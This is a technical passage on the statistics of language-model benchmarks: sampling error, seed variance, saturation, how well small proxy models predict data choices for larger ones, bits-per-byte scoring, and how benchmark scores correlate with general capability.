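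Averaging several tests reduces the error. For the average of HellaSwag, Winogrande, PIQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, it is

√(0.5² + 1.4² + 1.1² + 1.4² + 2.2²)/5 ≈ 0.6 points

Two models therefore have to differ by about 1.8 points on this average before the difference means anything. OpenBookQA contributes almost half of the variance, because it has only 500 questions but counts as much as HellaSwag.

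If a paper compares two equally good models on ten tests and checks each gap separately, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one gap will be significant at the 95% level, so a single significant win among ten results is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Comparing answers question by question

The gaps in the table are larger than necessary when both models answered the same questions, as they nearly always do. If a test happens to have many hard questions, both scores drop, and much of this shared error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

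The questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. Let *b* be the share of questions that only model A got right and *c* the share that only model B got right. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

Suppose two models score 60% and 58% on Winogrande. If their answers were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the questions, and the gap would have to reach 3.8 points to be statistically significant. If exactly one is right on only 20% of the questions, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.3 points and the threshold to 2.5.

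The two-point lead still isn't enough to show that A is better. Of the 253 questions that only one model answered correctly, A got 139 and B got 114. A fair coin tossed 253 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

The more alike two models are, the more this method helps. For example, if a compressed copy differs from the original on only 5% of the questions, a gap of 1.2 points on Winogrande would be statistically significant. However, the calculation needs each model's answer to every question, and papers usually publish only the totals.

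### Training the same model twice

A question-by-question comparison can show that one particular model is better than another. Developers usually want to know whether one training recipe is better than another, and chance in training also affects that comparison. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing it produces a different model from the same recipe.

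In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 pretraining datasets, using three random seeds for each billion-parameter model. On most of their ten tests, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some datasets. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs on the same dataset would differ by more than 5.5 points in one comparison out of 20. Comparing three-run averages instead would lower that threshold to 3.2 points. These worst-case figures probably overstate the true variation, because a standard deviation estimated from only three runs is rough and will sometimes be too high by chance.

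*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large score differences between eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the differences remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the starting values changed. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model and found that answers to individual HellaSwag questions varied a lot. Many of the endings are almost equally probable, so a small change in the model can change its choice. These changes largely cancel out over 10,000 questions, so the overall score can be stable even when individual answers are not.

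Scores also fluctuate within a single run. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge accuracy varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. Choosing the best of those checkpoints could produce an apparent gain even if the training recipe hadn't changed.

They then trained 20 more models of this size, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Tests that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). A developer who can train only one model can therefore use its late checkpoints to see which tests are unstable. But those checkpoints share most of their training, so comparing them may not reveal differences that arise early in training.

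For OLMo 2 1B, the standard deviation across late checkpoints ranged from 0.4% of the score on PIQA to 3.0% on OpenBookQA. It was 0.5% on HellaSwag, 0.8% on Winogrande, 2.1% on ARC-Challenge and 2.4% on BoolQ. For a model scoring 48% on OpenBookQA, 3.0% of the score is about 1.4 points.

Adding questions doesn't necessarily make a test stable. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a test of more than 30,000 questions, and scores on it fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on a subset of 300 ARC-Easy questions. Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions because, they argue, other sources of variation usually outweigh the precision gained from more. This is doubtful for HellaSwag, where the score of OLMo 2 1B fluctuates by only about 0.3 points between late checkpoints, far less than the sampling error on 1,000 questions. Magnusson and colleagues followed Gu and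 colleagues' OLMES rules, except that they used every available question.

Scores also vary between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs that differed only in their seed was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions.

### Two recent results

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests training a model on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without the brackets averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% with three seeds. Training on brackets first added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

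The smallest gain is more than three times the baseline's range, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it. The three seeds are weaker evidence against sampling error, because every run answered the same questions. If the two models' errors were independent, a gain of 1.8 points would be about the minimum needed to distinguish a real difference from sampling error on a five-test average. A question-by-question comparison would probably lower that minimum. The improvement is therefore probably real, at least for this configuration.

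In the same experiment, the effect of the brackets on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, while the baseline itself varied by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers might have concluded that the brackets helped with grammar or that they slightly hurt it.

A large difference can also be meaningless. Donaghy and colleagues report that Open-1B scores 36.2% on ARC-Challenge and OLMo 2 1B scores 26.1%, a gap far larger than the 3.9 points needed to exceed sampling error. Yet Open-1B trails by 14 to 20 points on HellaSwag, Winogrande and TriviaQA, and by 11 points on the average of the ten OLMES tests.

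The difference is probably due to the format. OLMo 2's score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, which is typical of a small model answering with letters, while Open-1B's score is typical of cloze scoring. Donaghy and colleagues took OLMo 2's ARC-Challenge score from its developers' report, so the two scores may come from different formats. A standard error measures only random variation, so it does not account for a mismatch like this.

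### Scores near the floor

A test can't separate two models that are both guessing. On Winogrande, a model that guesses will score between 47.2% and 52.8% in 95% of cases, and Pythia-1B's 52.7% is inside that range.

MMLU with lettered options has the same problem. Open-1B scores 25.9% and OLMo 2 1B scores 26.9%, both slightly above the 24.3% to 25.7% range for random guessing, but that doesn't prove either model can use its knowledge in this format. The compressed model that answered "A" to almost every MMLU question scored about 23%, so "A" is correct less often than the other letters, which must average nearly 26%. A model can therefore beat 25% just by favouring one of the more common letters.

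The one-point gap between the two models is also about the most that sampling error can produce. OLMo 2 1B was far ahead on most other tests but had almost no advantage on this one.

BoolQ's practical floor is 62%, the score from always answering "yes". OLMo-1B scored well below that, at 51.3%. Of the ten tests, Magnusson and colleagues considered their models' performance trivial only on BoolQ. BoolQ also shows that a small sampling error can be misleading. Heineman and colleagues point out that it has low statistical error but that its scores fluctuate a lot between checkpoints, perhaps because the balance between "yes" and "no" keeps shifting.

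Size alone doesn't determine when a model starts to score better than guessing. StableLM2-1.6B scores 82.3% on BoolQ, while Pythia-6.7B, with about four times as many parameters, scores 68.7%.

Scores near chance can also be steady, so low noise is useful only on a test where better models score higher. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, the 410-million-parameter model's answers varied least between seeds on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a math test, largely because it was near chance on all three.

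### Errors in the answer key

At the other end of the scale, wrong answer keys limit how high a score can go. Suppose a share *e* of the keys in a two-option test is wrong, and a model would choose the truly correct option on a share *t* of the questions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the faulty keys, its score is

*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e* = *e* + *t*(1 − 2*e*)

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 9. This hardly matters for small models, which score well below 95%, but it makes the last few points hard to interpret for strong ones. A model that scores 95% may already be answering every question correctly. If it scores 98%, it has probably learned some of the errors.

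Items with several good answers, like many in HellaSwag, similarly lower the ceiling. It is harder to show that faulty questions make a test noisier. Heineman and colleagues looked at the 20 MMLU subjects in which an earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions. Ten of them were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. They take this as evidence that a low ratio may indicate poor quality, but about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would be in both groups by chance.

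Large models may already be close to HellaSwag's ceiling. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, scores 89.5% on HellaSwag and 84.1% on Winogrande with five solved examples. DeepSeek's largest base model of 2026, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, scores slightly lower on both when given no examples. The set-ups differ, so the newer model isn't necessarily worse, but the scores suggest little room left for progress.

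### When is a test saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in 60 language model benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but lower, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score clearly higher.

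Their saturation index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE of the difference

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the top five are close together relative to the error, and near 0 when they are well separated. It doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

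The researchers rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. But the count depends heavily on their choice to replace the number of questions, *n*, with √*n* when calculating the standard error. They did this so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate the results, but it makes every test look less precise than it is.

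Suppose the top five models on HellaSwag score between 85.7% and 88.0%. If √*n* is used in place of the number of questions, the test counts as having about 100 questions, the error of the difference is 4.8 points, and the index is 0.79, which is highly saturated. With the real 10,042 questions, the error is 0.48 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the real sizes, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

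They also looked for properties that predict saturation. Age and test size had the most consistent effects in a statistical model that included all the properties together:

- **Age:** 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. On its own, the trend with age was not statistically significant.
- **Size:** Tests with more questions were less saturated. The formula partly guarantees this, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same scores.
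- **Secrecy:** Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, though, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.
- **Answer format:** Tests that require written answers were about as saturated as tests with fixed options.
- **Authorship:** Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

The 60 benchmarks include all twelve tests in the standard battery except the two ARC sets. But the index describes only the strongest models. A test can be useless for ranking those and still separate small models well, so developers of small models need to know how well it separates models of that size.

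### Where each test separates models

The results from Gu and colleagues cover models from Pythia-1B to Llama 3 70B. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of them. The last column divides the gain from Pythia-1B to Llama 2 7B by the smallest gap that can be distinguished from sampling error on the full test. This is roughly how many distinguishable steps the test has between those two models.

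| Test | Pythia-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Steps from 1B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 48.0 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 23 |
| MMLU | 31.1 | 46.2 | 79.8 | 14 |
| BoolQ | 56.8 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 12 |
| ARC-Easy | 63.4 | 84.0 | 97.7 | 8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.4 | 54.2 | 93.7 | 6 |
| Winogrande | 52.7 | 71.7 | 84.1 | 5 |
| SocialIQA | 46.4 | 59.6 | 78.9 | 4 |
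| PIQA | 68.9 | 77.5 | 91.6 | 3 |
| OpenBookQA | 40.4 | 57.8 | 93.4 | 3 |

HellaSwag is by far the best of these benchmarks at detecting small differences between small models, because it combines a large gain with many questions. PIQA and OpenBookQA are too coarse to detect most small improvements. BoolQ seems to separate models better than it does, because part of its gain lies below the 62% floor.

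The pattern changes above 7 billion parameters. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 70B, scores rise by only about 11 points on HellaSwag and six on BoolQ, but by more than 30 on each of ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU. Part of those larger gains comes from the switch to lettered options.

Heineman and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of computing, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The gap between the best and worst HellaSwag scores was 18% of the average score among models trained with about as much computing as OLMo 2 1B, and 2.8% among those comparable to OLMo 2 32B. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 40 to 8 on HellaSwag and from 9 to 2 on SocialIQA.

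TriviaQA's ratio fell much less, from 28 at the smallest scale to 27 at the largest, and was the highest of all the tests from 7 billion parameters upwards. It is therefore worth giving TriviaQA more weight and HellaSwag less when moving from 1-billion- to 7-billion-parameter models.

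## Do small models' scores predict what works at larger scale?

Developers who compare datasets by training small models usually want to choose data for a much larger model. Even a score gap well outside the noise is useful to them only if large models trained on the same datasets would rank in the same order. Small models' scores correctly predict which of two datasets will be better for larger models about four times out of five, at roughly 2% of the cost of training the larger models. But accuracy varies widely between tests, and most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the "large" model has only a billion parameters.

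### Counting correct decisions

Decision accuracy measures how often small models would lead a developer to the right choice. Suppose a team trains a small and a large model on each of four datasets and gets these invented scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 55% |
| B | 43% | 53% |
| C | 40% | 50% |
| D | 38% | 51% |

Four datasets make six pairs. The small models' scores rank four pairs correctly but wrongly put B above A and C above D, so decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing would give 50%. Kendall's tau is twice the decision accuracy minus one, so a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

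Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, so it can't show on its own how much a team loses by relying on its small models. Confusing C with D does no harm here, because the team wouldn't use either, but choosing B over A lowers the large model's score by two points.

### The DataDecide experiment

Measuring decision accuracy requires training the large models too, which small experiments are supposed to avoid. Magnusson and colleagues trained them on 25 datasets so that others could check their own methods against the results. They started from well-known collections of web text, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and made variants by removing sources such as code or Reddit, mixing two collections, or filtering the pages more strictly.

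On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 processor-hours to train. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla recommendation, because developers now usually train small models for longer than that. To save compute, they stopped the extra seeds' runs early for models below a billion parameters.

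The goal was to predict how the billion-parameter models ranked by average accuracy over three seeds and the ten OLMES tests, which do not include TriviaQA. All scores used the cloze formulation and the length corrections that Gu and colleagues prescribe.

Ranking the 25 datasets with 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of the 300 pairs right. Each run at that size takes about 2% of the computing of a billion-parameter run, so a team could try them all with about half the computing of one large run. The result depends somewhat on the details of the analysis, and Heineman and colleagues got 73% when they reanalysed the same family of models with an average of nine tests.

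Some misranked pairs are unavoidable because two runs on the same dataset can differ by a few points. Even a second set of billion-parameter models wouldn't reproduce the target ranking exactly.

Decision accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. With the same compute, Magnusson and colleagues got about the same decision accuracy from fully training a smaller model as from partly training a larger one. A developer can therefore stop a larger model's training early and still learn about as much as from a finished smaller model that used the same compute.

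The individual tests varied far more than the average suggests:

- **ARC-Easy** gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less computing than the target, which is roughly the cost of a model with 4 million parameters.
- **MMLU and ARC-Challenge** were also predictable at low cost.
- **HellaSwag, SocialIQA and Winogrande** told developers little until the small models passed a certain amount of computing, and then improved steadily.
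- **BoolQ** did no better than guessing until the "small" models were partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models themselves.

HellaSwag's result here is surprising because it separates finished small models better than any other test in the battery. But those models came from different developers and differed in almost everything. Models that differ only in their training data score much closer together, so HellaSwag's precision helps less.

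### Signal and noise

A test can mislead a developer because the datasets produce nearly equal scores or because the scores fluctuate too much. Heineman and colleagues combine both problems in one number:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints / its average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is measured across several models trained with similar amounts of computing, and the noise is measured at the end of a single training run. Dividing by the average makes tests with different scales comparable. At the scale of OLMo 2 1B, for example, models' scores spread about as widely on ARC-Challenge as on HellaSwag, but ARC-Challenge scores fluctuate about four times as much, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 9, compared with 40 for HellaSwag.

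To test whether the ratio is useful, they calculated it for small DataDecide models with 60 to 750 million parameters and compared it with decision accuracy, which is how well those models predicted the order of the billion-parameter ones. The correlation across tests was 0.79, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone predicted little. Defining signal as the standard deviation between models worked almost as well as using the gap between the best and worst, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact definition.

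This lets developers choose tests without using large models. They can also reduce noise by averaging the scores of a model's last five checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for 60-million-parameter models, decision accuracy on the average of 30 tests rose from 62% to 69%. Averaging the large models' checkpoint scores as well raised it to 77%, partly because the ranking being predicted became more stable.

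Dropping a test's low-ratio parts can also help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted the large models' order 2.6 points better than all 57 subjects did.

### Why probabilities improve before accuracy does

Another way to get more out of a small model is to replace accuracy with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / bytes in the correct answer

In the earlier question about which gas plants use, the model gave "oxygen" a probability of 0.12 and "carbon dioxide" 0.09. A probability of 0.09 corresponds to 3.47 bits (−log₂ 0.09), and "carbon dioxide" has 14 bytes, so the score is 0.25 bits per byte. If further training raises the probability of "carbon dioxide" to 0.11, bits per byte falls to 0.23, but accuracy doesn't change because "oxygen" still has the higher probability. At 0.13 the answer counts as correct, although the model didn't change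 in any special way at that point.

Heineman and colleagues used 150-million-parameter models to predict how the billion-parameter models would rank, once with each test's usual score (exact match for TriviaQA, accuracy for the rest) and once with bits per byte. The table shows decision accuracy and the signal-to-noise ratios of the billion-parameter models.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
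|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 24.2 | 65.7% | 82.7% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
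| Winogrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |

On most tests, small models' scores predict what works at larger scale much better when measured in bits per byte instead of accuracy. Accuracy on Winogrande and BoolQ predicts no better than chance. Bits per byte makes Winogrande moderately useful, but it doesn't help on PIQA and is slightly worse than accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

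The table also shows that a high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. BoolQ has the highest ratio with bits per byte, yet it gets more than a third of the pairs wrong. The spread in its scores may mostly reflect how readily a model replies "yes" or "no" at all. TriviaQA has the highest ratio with the usual scoring, but that ratio was measured on billion-parameter models. At 150 million parameters, models answer so few questions correctly that the ranking is much less reliable.

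The two decision accuracies probably don't refer to the same prediction. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the small and large models ranked on the same measure, so the last column would show how well small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, not how well it predicts their accuracy.

The results for mathematics support this reading. Bits per byte reached a decision accuracy of 77% on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct solution to predict large models' *accuracy* on these two tests, they did barely better than guessing. Their decision accuracy exceeded 80% only when they also ranked the large models by probability.

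Even so, small models' probabilities often predict larger models' accuracy well. Magnusson and colleagues used them to rank more than 80% of pairs correctly by accuracy on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, with 0.01% of the target model's computing, about the amount needed to train a 10-million-parameter model. On two programming tests, using the small models' probabilities instead of their accuracy raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from chance to about 80%.

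### What the probabilities pick up

It's tempting to conclude that probabilities work because they change smoothly. Magnusson and colleagues tested this by comparing five measures, four of which are continuous. The table shows their values for the question about plants if "nitrogen" has a probability of 0.05 and "helium" 0.02. (In the experiment they also adjusted for the length of each option.)

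| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option is the most probable, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct option | 0.09 |
| Total probability | Sum over all options, right and wrong | 0.28 |
| Normalised probability | Correct probability divided by total probability | 0.32 |
| Margin | Correct probability minus the highest wrong one | −0.03 |

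Correct probability and total probability gave the best predictions at most small scales. Normalised probability and margin are also continuous, but they behaved much like accuracy. The advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out the comparison between right and wrong answers.

Total probability doesn't depend on which option is correct. A model gets a high value by assigning high probability to all the options, including the wrong ones. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this value shows how much text on the test's subject the model was trained on. Training on a dataset with a lot of science text makes both "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide" more probable after a science question, and a large model trained on that dataset will probably also learn which one is right.

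This can be a good guide for a developer choosing training data, but a small model's results can point to the right decision even when the model shows none of the ability being tested. Misleading results are also easy to produce, for example with a dataset full of text that matches the test's style but contains the wrong facts.

This advantage shrinks as the small models grow. On several tests, correct and total probability hardly improved with size and sometimes got worse. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong options tended to overtake them. This fits the Oslo study of evaluation set-ups, in which probability beat accuracy by much less for larger models.

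### Predicting the score itself

Ranking datasets using models of one size assumes that the order won't change as models grow. But one dataset may help small models more, while another helps large models more. Fitting a scaling law for each dataset could in principle detect this, because it estimates a trend from models of several sizes and extends it to the target size.

Accuracy doesn't follow a simple curve, so the usual method has two steps. The first predicts the loss *L*, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answers, from the amount of computing *C*:

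*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^α + *E*

The second converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(*L*) = *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

A program finds the values of *A*, α, *E*, *a*, *b*, *k* and *L*₀ that best fit the small models' results. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *L*₀ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest. When *k* is negative, *b* is close to chance level.

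Here is an invented example for a four-option test. The loss starts at 1.60, *E* is 0.5 and α is 0.1. For the second step, *a* is 0.7, *b* is 0.25, *k* is −6 and *L*₀ is 0.9.

| Computing | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.60 | 26% |
| 10× | 1.37 | 29% |
| 100× | 1.19 | 35% |
| 1,000× | 1.05 | 45% |
| 10,000× | 0.94 | 56% |

The first tenfold increase in computing produces the largest drop in loss but the smallest gain in accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see little progress and might wrongly conclude that the training data was poor. Extrapolation is also risky, because it would be hard to tell from the first two rows alone where the S-curve starts to rise steeply.

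Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method. Some changed the number of fitted parameters, some predicted accuracy directly from compute, and some ignored the first half of each training run or added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same amount of compute.

The five best versions of the method, using all the smaller models, predicted the billion-parameter models' accuracy with an average error of 2.6 to 3.2 points. That is about as large as the gain from a good data filter. The error matters less for ranking datasets if the method overestimates them all by a similar amount, since the errors then cancel out. The other three versions missed by 17 to 65 points. The worst tried to separate the effects of model size and amount of training text, which is hardly possible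 here because every model had the same number of tokens per parameter.

Scaling laws might still help. The trends for different datasets often crossed, although Magnusson and colleagues couldn't always distinguish real crossings from noise. If two trends really cross between the small and large sizes, ranking the datasets by their small-scale results puts them in the wrong order. A better extrapolation method could avoid that mistake.

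### Why accuracy is hard to forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the wrong answer options. The probability of the correct answer tends to rise predictably as models grow, but accuracy also depends on how the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers change. If the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", rises from 0.09 to 0.14 while "oxygen" rises from 0.12 to 0.15, the model has learned something but still answers incorrectly. The results with total probability and margin fit this explanation well.

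*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. Both findings make it hard to know in advance what a large model will score.

Inaccurate forecasts matter less when choosing between datasets, because a ranking can be useful even if the predicted scores are off. Heineman and colleagues fitted two-step scaling laws to a family of smaller models and predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B. The table shows the size of their prediction errors alongside the decision accuracies from 150-million-parameter models.

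| Test | Error in predicted 13B accuracy | Decision accuracy, 150M to 1B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 points | 74.3% |
| SocialIQA | 0.5 points | 55.0% |
| PIQA | 0.9 points | 73.3% |
| MMLU | 1.7 points | 89.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.1 points | 93.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.4 points | 83.3% |
| Winogrande | 10.0 points | 49.7% |

The forecast for SocialIQA was almost perfect, but small models' accuracy on it hardly helped to rank datasets. The forecast for ARC-Easy was five points off, but its dataset rankings were excellent. So a developer can't justify using a test to choose data by showing that its scores follow a smooth curve.

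These errors come from a single large model, so some of the small errors may be luck. Forecasts were generally worse on tests where the 13-billion-parameter model's score fluctuated more between checkpoints (correlation of 0.65). Heineman and colleagues point out that an error smaller than this fluctuation can only be a coincidence.

### How developers use these results

The Allen Institute for AI, which did much of this research, built the findings into OlmoBaseEval, the collection of tests it used to develop Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues describe separate suites for small and large models. The Base Easy suite, for models with less than about a billion parameters, uses bits per byte for every test. It covers most of the standard battery, plus mathematics and programming. The Base Main suite, for larger models, uses the usual scoring methods, with answer letters for some tests and cloze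 for others.

To decide which tests to average together, they collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models and grouped tests on which the models ranked similarly. Tests with written answers grouped with cloze tests rather than tests scored by letter. HellaSwag, Winogrande and LAMBADA are therefore grouped with reading and trivia tests, while ARC, MMLU and PIQA, which are scored by letter, are in other groups. A test's format seems to affect a model's rank as much as the subject does.

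They also checked that models with better bits per byte on the Easy suite tended to do better on the Main suite. Decisions made with small models rely on this link. At a billion parameters, the mixture of web topics they had chosen with 30-million-parameter models improved bits per byte by 0.056 on average compared with the topics' natural proportions, though it made 13 of 54 tests slightly worse.

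Other researchers have tried to make even smaller models useful for predicting reasoning. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, introduce a method called rBridge. A very small model often finds a test's official answer improbable simply because a bare answer doesn't look like ordinary text. rBridge replaces it with an explanation:

1. A strong model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
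2. The small model reads this reasoning, and the program records how improbable it finds each token.
3. The program gives more weight to tokens that the strong model was confident about. This should emphasise the necessary steps over the choice of wording.
4. It averages the weighted values. Lower is better.

Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on DataDecide's 25 datasets. They used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to predict the cloze accuracy of the billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The other measures they tried needed at least 100 times as much computing to match its results. Generating the reasoning for rBridge costs less than $10 per test.

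These results cover only two tests, and Trillion Labs, which developed the method, paid for the research. Using an explanation seems to matter more than the weighting. In another experiment, predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from a one-billion-parameter model's results were off by an average of 1.38 points with the weights and 1.46 without them.

That experiment was also easier than choosing data. Both models trained on the same dataset, and only the amount of training varied, so a good fit mainly shows that both improved with more training. When Koh and colleagues applied the fitted curves to a second dataset and a 7-billion-parameter model, they correctly predicted the better dataset on all five tests. But they overestimated the new model's CommonsenseQA accuracy by almost ten points, and comparing two datasets isn't enough to establish how reliable the method is.

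In the E2LM competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, participants tried to design better tests for the early stages of training. The organisers supplied models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, including checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens. They judged entries partly on whether the early rankings still held after a trillion tokens. This applies the idea of decision accuracy to prediction across training time instead of model size.

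### When a score predicts only itself

Nearly all of these experiments use a small model's result on a test to predict a larger model's result on the same test. High decision accuracy therefore shows that the result is stable as models grow, not that the test measures what its name suggests. If HellaSwag mostly measures familiarity with ordinary prose, a decision accuracy of 95% means small models' scores can predict which dataset will make a larger model more familiar with ordinary prose.

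The target models are also small by current standards. DataDecide's largest models trained on 100 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one ratio of text to parameters and that their 25 datasets may not represent future ones. They varied only the data, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about how well small models can guide the choice of an architecture.

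Stronger evidence would come from tests that played no part in the decision. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four such tests while developing Olmo 3, including BBH (a varied set of difficult tasks), LBPP (programming) and MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The table compares the finished 7-billion-parameter model with its predecessor.

| Test | Role in development | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
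| HellaSwag | Used | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| Winogrande | Used | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | Used | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K | Used | 67.1 | 75.5 |
| BBH | Kept aside | 49.6 | 63.5 |
| LBPP | Kept aside | 3.1 | 17.1 |
| MMLU Pro | Kept aside | 33.1 | 37.3 |

The gains on the held-out tests suggest that the improvement wasn't limited to the scores the developers were tracking. The two models differ in more than their data mixtures, so we can't credit all of the gains to the small-scale experiments. But the new model is worse on HellaSwag, Winogrande and trivia. A team that judged the new recipe only by those three tests would have rejected it, even if its small models had predicted all three results perfectly.

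## Do equal scores mean equal capability?

Researchers use scores on the standard battery to argue that a model with much higher scores is more capable in general, and that two models with the same scores can do the same things. There is good evidence for the first claim. The second is much harder to show, because a model can lose an ability that none of the tests requires, and because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out.

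### Most scores rise together

A table of benchmark scores has a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis finds the weighted average of the columns, called the first component, that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, the first component accounts for most of the variation.

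*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this for 77 base models from 21 families. The eight tests included HellaSwag, Winogrande, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, as well as tests of mathematics, programming, truthfulness and other languages. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

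The first component also follows the computing used in training. Within a model family *f*, such as Llama 2, a model's score *S* on the component is roughly

*S* ≈ θ_f log *C* + ν_f

where *C* is the amount of computing, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for that family. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore adds about the same amount to *S*. The line fitted well (R² above 0.9), although some families gained more from the same computing than others. Ruan and colleagues could even predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks where a model acts as an agent, using only the results of weaker models.

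*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with 12 tests, half of them from the standard battery. One component captured 78.3% of the variation among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. The researchers were testing whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure general capability. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by a language model, is often used to judge how well a model follows people's preferences. Its correlation with the component was 0.79 for chat models, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between the capability tests.

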